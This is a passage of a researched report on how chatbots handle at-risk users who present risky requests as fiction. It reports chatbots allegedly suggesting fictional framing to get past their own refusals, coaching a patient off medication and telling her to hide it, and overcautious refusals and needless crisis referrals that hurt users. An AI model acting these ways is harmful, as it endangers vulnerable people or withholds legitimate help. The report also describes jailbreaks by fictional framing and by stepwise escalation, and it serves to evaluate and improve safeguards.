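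Some news reports state as fact that Adam used fictional framing. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* says that he got past the safeguards by presenting his requests as material for writing, and that ChatGPT had suggested this. Slashdot's *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Role In Son's Suicide* quotes a TechCrunch article that also says he claimed to be writing a story. Both reports cover the lawsuit and probably rely on the same chats, so they add little independent confirmation.

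No court has made a finding on any of this. The case is one of 12 against OpenAI that a San Francisco court is handling together after a hearing on 30 January 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) dates the order combining them to February. In May, the article listed questions that were still open, including whether a chatbot is legally a product and whether the First Amendment protects its output. By autumn 2026, the press had reported no ruling, settlement or trial date in the Raines' case.

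### Hiding intent, speaking indirectly and writing about oneself

A depressed mother who invents a character because she expects a refusal is hiding her intent. If she instead writes that her family would manage fine without her, she is being truthful but indirect, and she may hope that somebody will notice. She may also want to write a story about a mother like herself, perhaps because it is easier than writing about her own life. The chatbot could receive a request for a story in both the first and third cases, but the request would be a trick only in the first.

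Clinicians who test chatbots think people at risk usually speak indirectly. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that Mpathic, a Seattle company, tested six major models. For its suicide test, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role-played conversations of 10 to 15 turns each. The models generally handled explicit risk better than subtle signs. They did worse on eating disorders, where the test included users who described harmful behaviour as dieting, discipline or fitness.

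Mpathic's chief executive, Grin Lord, said that most people don't state that they are at risk but show it through their behaviour over time. Her claim is plausible, but it is a professional judgment rather than a count, and Mpathic has a commercial interest in the problem because AI companies pay it for advice. The eating disorder cases also show that people can give a misleading purpose without lying, since someone who is ill may sincerely believe that she is only getting fit.

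Experts often disagree about what an indirect message means. For *Between Help and Harm*, four people with backgrounds in psychology, mental health or lived experience of it labelled each of 206 messages as one of six kinds of crisis or as no crisis. Their agreement was moderate (average kappa 0.55). When one labelled a message as an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. For risk-taking behaviour, this happened 36% of the time. They seldom confused the other categories, which include suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

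The study then gave five models 2,046 other messages, three times each. The models received each message without any earlier conversation, so they couldn't use an earlier disclosure to interpret an ambiguous remark. The messages came from 12 public datasets that included counselling transcripts, support forums and artificial conversations. People who write to a counsellor or a support forum usually do so to talk about their troubles, so the study is better evidence about indirect speech than about deliberate concealment.

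It also can't show how common either is among ordinary users. According to the paper, its mix of messages mirrors real-world prevalence, but 18.6% of them expressed suicidal thoughts, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 0.05% for ChatGPT messages. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the paper's messages came from mental health datasets, which should contain far more signs of risk than ChatGPT messages in general.

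Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, ran a larger test. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviours, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most models were too willing to help with creative writing about suicide, farewell notes and similar tasks, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said that models aren't good at detecting this distress and still help.

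These failures don't require the user to lie. A man in despair who asks for help with a poem about suicide may really want the poem, so teaching a model to doubt people who claim to be writers wouldn't help. The model would have to notice his distress and respond to it, whether or not it helped with the poem. Transluce's researchers decided what the simulated users were like, so their results show how models respond to such requests but not how often real people make them.

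Someone at risk may also get harmful advice by asking openly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a later suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy who died in February 2026. They allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication and told her not to mention it at a doctor's appointment. DeepSeek gave the supposed novelist similar help, but the reported allegations in Wan's case involve no invented character. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. The claims are unproven, and the suit joins the coordinated cases against the company.

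### How often a story request comes from someone at risk

Nobody has established how often a request for a story comes from a person in danger. An estimated 1.35 million people a week show ChatGPT explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of them also used fictional framing to get risky information, that would be 13,500 people a week, and McBain would still be right about most conversations. The 1% is a made-up figure, and the number would be 135 at 0.01% or 135,000 at 10%.

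How a chatbot should answer a novelist depends on a different figure, the share of such requests that come from people at risk. That share depends on how many harmless writers ask for the same thing. Suppose the 13,500 people each make one request. If a million people in all make such requests, about 1.4% of them are at risk. If only 50,000 do, the share is 27%. A chatbot could justifiably give a fairly open answer to many questions if the share were 1.4%, but would need to be much more cautious if it were 27%.

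The share probably also changes as safeguards improve. People have little reason to invent a character while a chatbot answers plain requests, but more may try a cover story if it starts refusing those requests. Adam Raine's alleged claim about a character came immediately after a refusal. Such claims could therefore become more common even if few appear in old conversations.

AI companies could use their conversation logs to estimate how often people at risk use fictional framing. They could collect requests that ask for risky health information for a story, then check whether the same accounts showed signs of distress in other conversations. If the complaint is accurate, this would have identified Adam easily. The estimate would be rough, though much better than a guess, because it would miss people who never reveal their distress or who use a second account, and would wrongly include depressed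 writers who really are working on a book.

Researchers could also use logs to test McBain's objection more directly, by counting how often people mention a novel, a friend or a school project in their first request and how often they do so only after a refusal. Some people in the second group would be honest, since honest writers also explain themselves after a refusal. To separate them from people hiding something, the researchers could compare refusals of risky questions with mistaken refusals of harmless ones, where users have no dangerous intent to hide. If false purposes are common, new explanations should appear more often after the risky questions.

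Such a study would examine very private conversations, including some in which people describe suicidal thoughts. Researchers could reduce the intrusion by keeping the messages inside the company, having a model classify them, and publishing only totals. Outsiders would have to trust the company's classification, though independent researchers could check a sample with the users' consent.

The transcripts in the lawsuits can't show how often people at risk use fictional framing, even if the court makes all of them public. Families and lawyers bring cases when something has gone badly wrong, so the conversations are unlikely to be typical. The transcripts could still show whether other people used fictional framing, and whether the chatbot or the user proposed it.

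A confidential survey could reach people who can't be identified from their logs. In the survey of women about postnatal screening, one in five said they had not always answered honestly, so some people will admit to concealment afterwards. McBain and colleagues already survey young Americans about seeking mental health advice from chatbots. They could ask the same group whether they had ever given a chatbot a false reason for a question, and whether they had done so because it had refused to answer.

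## Safeguards against fictional framing and their cost to legitimate users

Developers have to decide what a chatbot should write for someone who says she is working on a novel, without knowing how often people give false reasons for their requests. Some safeguards check the reply, some check the earlier conversation, and others depend on who the user is.

### Judging the reply whatever the purpose

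The simplest rule is for a chatbot to disregard the fictional framing and give a character only the advice it would give a patient. Dishonest users then gain nothing by saying the request is for fiction, honest writers don't have to prove that it is, and the chatbot doesn't have to decide whether a claim like the one attributed to Adam Raine is believable.

But somebody has to specify which advice the chatbot should withhold, and companies have said little about this for most conditions. The statements that Northeastern University quotes from Anthropic and Google are about people in distress, not requests for fiction. Anthropic says it trained Claude to treat such situations with care and, where appropriate, to connect users with crisis support. Google says it is training Gemini to recognise an acute situation and direct the person to real-world help.

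OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out more detailed rules for how its models should behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict. Some of the rules are fixed, while others are defaults that a user can change. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the fixed rules mostly prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the order of priority. Saying that a request is for a novel shouldn't affect how a fixed rule applies, but it could reasonably affect a default.

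*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec called "Do not encourage self-harm" and another about supporting users in mental health discussions. The Raine family's lawyers allege that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content that same month. Both could be true, since a company can let its chatbot discuss self-harm and still forbid it to encourage self-harm. Neither rule's title clearly covers a mother who wants to mislead her doctor.

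In OpenAI's clearest statement on fiction, published that September, its chief executive wrote that the model should not give instructions for suicide by default, but should help an adult write a fictional story that depicts one (Altman, 2025, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*). He didn't say whether the story could include the instructions. If the ban on instructions also applies to fiction, a novelist can still get her scene, but without a usable method. Otherwise, any adult can get the method by mentioning a story. Altman describes the policy as extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm, which suggests that the ban does apply to fiction.

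A published rule is also weak evidence of what a chatbot will do. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and partly because models sometimes learn something other than what the company intended.

### Answering the story without the usable detail

A chatbot can ignore the stated purpose of a request and still help with the user's book. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to do this. Earlier training taught models to answer fully or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The paper illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more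 suspicious. A user could disguise a request in much the same way by presenting it as part of a novel.

A safe completion gives as much help as the safety rules allow. In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. In the second stage, it produces replies and receives a reward for each. One score, *h*, measures how helpful the reply is, and another, *s*, measures how well it follows the safety policy. Both run from 0 to 1:

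reward = *h* × *s*

A response with a severe violation gets a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as suggesting a good alternative or clearly explaining a refusal.

Suppose the novelist asks for a scene in which a mother with postpartum depression hides it from her health visitor. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

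| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene with wording a patient could reuse | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Scene that conveys her fear but leaves the deception vague | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The third reply earns by far the highest reward. But if the policy doesn't count advice on deceiving a clinician as a violation, the first reply gets a safety score of 1 and a reward of 0.9, and training favours the coaching. Safe completions therefore protect only against harms written into the policy. Yuan and colleagues report results for illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive personal information, but not for self-harm or hiding an illness.

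The third reply could be a good scene. The mother dreads the visit because she thinks a truthful answer will prove she is a bad mother. The narrator can say that the mother lies and show how lying hurts her, without giving an answer that would fool a real health visitor. The reader might notice that she no longer cares about things she used to love, while her husband blames tiredness. In a later chapter somebody asks one more question, as Karmakar did with her patient, and the mother finally talks. The novel can then follow her into treatment, with the relief and awkwardness that might involve.

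The chatbot could add a sentence or two outside the scene saying that the illness is treatable and that a GP, midwife or health visitor can help. A novelist can use this for her plot or ignore it. If the user is really the patient, she learns that her fear is common and that treatment exists, but not how to avoid treatment.

Some writers will want exact dialogue for artistic reasons. They can write it themselves, which is a fairly small loss when the rest of the scene is there. A greater weakness is that the novelist can keep asking for more precision until the scene contains the coaching. Yuan and colleagues describe jailbreaks in other fields that move from general discussion to specifics in this way. The chatbot has to apply the same limit to every draft.

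The evidence for safe-completion training is fairly good in the areas OpenAI tested. Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5's reasoning version on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe replies 9 percentage points more often when the intent was unclear and 10 points more often when it was malicious. Because these models differ in many ways besides safety training, the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in that respect. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%.

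The failures were usually milder too. Among unsafe replies to questions about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Of the two smaller models, however, the safe-completion version did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 this way, yet the newest ChatGPT version in the 2026 Northeastern study still failed often, perhaps because the company's policy didn't cover most of the conditions.

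*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. The chatbot would tell the novelist that it won't write the misleading answers, then offer to write the mother's thoughts instead. Users may care whether a chatbot is open about what it leaves out. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who use chatbots for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One user preferred blunt refusals to gentle redirections because she could at least tell when the chatbot was refusing. A safe completion that leaves something out without saying so could bother her more than a refusal, so the chatbot should probably say what it has omitted.

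### Checking the whole conversation

A safeguard that checks only the latest request can miss an earlier statement that the user wants to hurt herself. The persistent safeguard proposed in 2025 depends on checking the whole conversation, which catches such statements. Safe completions also take some account of intent. Under OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour, the model should decline politely if the user clearly says that she intends harm, even when the information is general enough to give to anybody else.

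Context can also help an honest writer. Someone who has discussed six chapters with the chatbot is probably writing a book, although a determined person could paste in chapters from elsewhere. Context doesn't help when a user mentions a novel in her first message and then says nothing that reveals her purpose.

When the context is unclear, a chatbot could ask about the purpose before refusing, as several people in the study by Tang and colleagues wanted. One clinician described how professionals ask a suicidal patient about her plans, intent and access to means, and become more concerned as the answers become more serious. A chatbot could use this gradual approach, but it can't see the patient's face or check what she says.

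A chatbot that lists acceptable purposes when asking why a user wants information shows the user which excuse to give, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Adam Raine. An open question about what the user hopes to do with the answer reveals less about which purposes the chatbot will accept.

Chatbots sometimes suggest fiction when the user hasn't mentioned it. One user Tang and colleagues interviewed asked about the ritual use of a prayer, and the chatbot declined but offered to talk about fiction instead. She found this insulting because she was asking about her actual religious practice. The suggestion was only clumsy in her case, but after a dangerous request it could show the user how to get around the refusal.

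### Filters on replies

A filter that checks the chatbot's replies can detect usable advice even when a filter on the user's messages would find only a novelist's question about her book. The reply filter is separate from the chatbot, so the user's explanation doesn't influence it directly, and developers can change it without retraining the main model.

OpenAI's December 2025 rules for teenagers came with classifiers that scan for prompts about self-harm or abuse in real time, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*. GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles*, an anonymous blog post, recommends that companies building on OpenAI's models for young users add their own check on outputs, including for eating disorder content. The advice is sensible, but the post includes no test of how well it works.

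Fiction is difficult for such a filter. Many novels contain a character who lies to a doctor, and a filter that blocked every such scene would make the chatbot much less useful for serious fiction. A filter that blocked only explicit instructions might allow a line of dialogue that a patient could repeat to a real doctor. Either filter would also need to consider several replies together, because a user can ask for a scene in pieces that look harmless separately.

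When the filter finds a problem, the product also needs a better response than a standard rejection, since bare rejections removed useful guidance in the MedHarm tests. Having the main model try again, with an instruction to remove the usable detail, would probably serve the novelist better. Recording a problem isn't enough, since according to the Raine complaint the conversations continued despite the flags.

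### Different rules by age

OpenAI treats creative writing about suicide differently depending on the user's age. In the September 2025 post, Altman said the company would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with under-18s, even in a creative writing setting. If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

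OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), published on 18 December, is worded more softly. It says that the model should take extra care when discussing suicide and self-harm with teenagers, but it doesn't repeat the September statement about creative writing, so it is unclear whether OpenAI relaxed the rule or just described it differently. The position is firmer on romantic and sexual role-play with under-18s, where ContentGrip reports that a fictional, historical or educational purpose makes no difference.

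Besides suicide, the December rules call for extra care over dangerous substances, body image, disordered eating and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. A 15-year-old who wants to hide an eating disorder from her parents would seem to fall under at least two of these. OpenAI's rules therefore cover some of the neglected topics, at least for teenagers.

To identify users under 18, OpenAI estimates age from how a person uses ChatGPT, and it applies the teenage rules when it is unsure. The company told Fortune (2025) in October that adults would have ways to prove their age and unlock adult features. Google has been testing similar estimates based on search history, YouTube viewing and the age of the account, according to Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, which also raises the question of how people can challenge a wrong classification.

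Even a fairly accurate system would restrict many adults. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the system identifies 90% of them but misclassifies 10% of adults. It would apply the teenage rules to 90 teenagers and 90 adults, and miss 10 teenagers. GuardML says that OpenAI published no results from adversarial tests of the under-18 rules when it announced them, so outsiders have little evidence of how well the rules work.

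Some adults would have to prove their age with identification to get help with a chapter about suicide. Altman admits that asking for ID compromises adults' privacy but considers it worthwhile. Taken literally, the September rule would also stop a 16-year-old from getting help with a new ending for *Romeo and Juliet*.

Age rules would have applied to Adam Raine. They don't protect most mothers with postpartum depression, who are adults, and an adult in despair may get more help with a story about suicide than a healthy teenager would. They also miss adults' requests about children. In the Northeastern test about an underage girl and drugs, checking the account holder's age would not have revealed the danger, which was in the message.

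### Verified professional access

Some people need details that a public chatbot should withhold. A psychiatrist may want to know how patients conceal symptoms so that she can recognise when they do, and a researcher may need examples to train clinicians. A company could give fuller answers to users who prove they have a relevant licence or job.

*A Case for Leveraging Generative AI to Expand and Enhance Training* (2025) gives a reason to treat clinicians differently. Clinicians must follow ethics codes, professional standards and the law, and they make the decisions when AI only supports their training. Chatbots that support patients directly have no comparable code and face no clear legal consequences. The argument is about training mental health workers, but it also applies to professional access more generally.

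A licence shows that someone is qualified, but she may still be unwell. A midwife, for example, can have postpartum depression, and she may be more reluctant than most people to tell a colleague. Accounts can also be shared or stolen. A company could reduce these risks by keeping records and by withholding the most dangerous details even from professionals, but clinicians might then worry about how it uses the records.

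A separate route for professionals does little for novelists, who have no licence to show. Requiring a publisher's contract instead would exclude beginners and most self-published authors, and it wouldn't show that a writer was safe. Carers usually have no credentials either, although a father trying to understand his daughter's illness may need detailed information more urgently than a doctor does. If a company gave everyone else worse answers because professionals had their own route, the people with the least access to care would probably lose most.

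### What the law requires

Law may influence which conditions get protection. According to Tang and colleagues, California's SB 243, a companion chatbot law the governor approved in October 2025, requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to report on how they use their protocols. They mention no similar duty for eating disorders, addiction or postpartum depression.

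This could help explain why chatbots protect suicide and self-harm better than other topics. A company has a clear legal reason to build and monitor a suicide protocol, and perhaps no comparable reason to define harmful advice about bipolar disorder. This is an inference, and Tang and colleagues make a different point, that such laws may encourage standard replies that are easy to defend legally but ignore the person's circumstances.

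The law can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was already strengthening its protections in September 2025, after the Raine lawsuit and before the governor approved the law. The chatbots in the Northeastern study also come from companies with different markets and legal risks. Lawsuits and publicity about deaths probably mattered earlier, and the law may now help keep attention on the topic.

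Medical device rules could cover more conditions, because they concern what a product does for a patient. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* argues that chatbots offering therapy almost certainly count as medical devices, but says the US Food and Drug Administration has issued no explicit guidance for them. Even with such guidance, a general chatbot helping with a novel might fall outside the rules, because people wouldn't call that treatment.

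### What refusals cost

A novelist who is wrongly refused loses a scene or some time, but a patient who has finally described her problem may take the refusal more personally. Tang and colleagues found that users often experienced a refusal as a loss of support from a chatbot that had seemed friendly. One said he felt "kind of betrayed", though he knew it was only a machine. Another felt ashamed when the chatbot called her topic inappropriate.

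The advice that came with a refusal could also be unhelpful. One disabled user found suggestions such as taking a walk upsetting, and was wary of crisis lines because she feared calling might bring the police. Another said he obviously knew he could see a doctor. People had often turned to a chatbot because they distrusted professional care or couldn't get it, so a referral left them with the same problem. One user went to Gemini after ChatGPT refused her.

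The professionals in the study generally still supported referral because they thought a chatbot's replies were too unpredictable for someone in crisis. However, one of them said that merely giving a crisis number could feel as if the AI were hanging up. One user was angry at the time but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, which made the advice much easier to follow.

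Tang and colleagues also surveyed 32 users and 21 professionals, asking them to rate examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' 4.07, both close to the middle of the scale. With so few people and such varied answers, the difference may be due to chance. The examples came mainly from online complaints, and only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves while seeking support. The study is good evidence that refusals can hurt, but it can't show how often they do.

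It also suggests some easy improvements. Users preferred a chatbot to describe a refusal as its own limitation rather than their misconduct. They also wanted it to keep talking with them after refusing, and one clinician suggested letting the person choose between sources of help. A chatbot could do all of this without revealing anything dangerous. For example, it could still talk with a mother whose story prompted a refusal about why she wanted to write it.

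*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* tested four models as therapists. In one test, the models responded to 250 artificial scenes from prolonged exposure therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which patients revisit a frightening memory and stay with it. Three AI judges scored the replies.

The models often interrupted the exercise by telling the patient to concentrate on her breathing or the room. This may be kind in ordinary conversation, but it can reinforce the avoidance that the therapy is meant to reduce. Between 34% and 42% of replies from three of the models contained the phrase "you are safe". The judges also flagged 274 cases where a model mentioned crisis services inappropriately, only two of them from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

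In 49 cases, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite treated a memory as a current event. When one patient recalled a hostage situation, the model told her to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene. The test didn't include fiction, but a model that makes this mistake with memories could plausibly make it with a chapter of a novel.

The paper's title overstates what the tests can support. No patients took part, so the researchers measured departures from a treatment method rather than harm. AI judges, not clinicians, scored the replies, and they disagreed considerably about whether the replies were appropriate, with averages of 0.52 from the strictest judge and 0.90 from the most lenient. Only six scenes involved imminent risk, and Sonnet's appropriateness score for those scenes is 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another.

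The researchers also didn't compare models with and without safety training, so they can't be sure that the training caused the interruptions. The models may have lacked information about this unusual therapy. General training in being supportive could also produce the same behaviour, because comforting a frightened person is normally the right thing to do.

A second test used exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy in which the therapist helps a client question an unhelpful thought. The models did well on 146 ordinary exercises. The researchers then added remarks about distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to 29 of them. The judges noticed safety messages in 31% of their assessments of Sonnet, up from 0.7%, while the small model GPT-OSS-20B more often left the exercise unfinished. Qwen and Gemini continued the exercises almost exactly as before.

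The paper treats Qwen's and Gemini's steadiness as a success, because the models had instructions to mention crisis services only if the danger was imminent. Sonnet usually completed the exercise and then asked about the client's safety. Many therapists would want to ask that too if a client mentioned thoughts of hurting herself, even during an exercise about housework.
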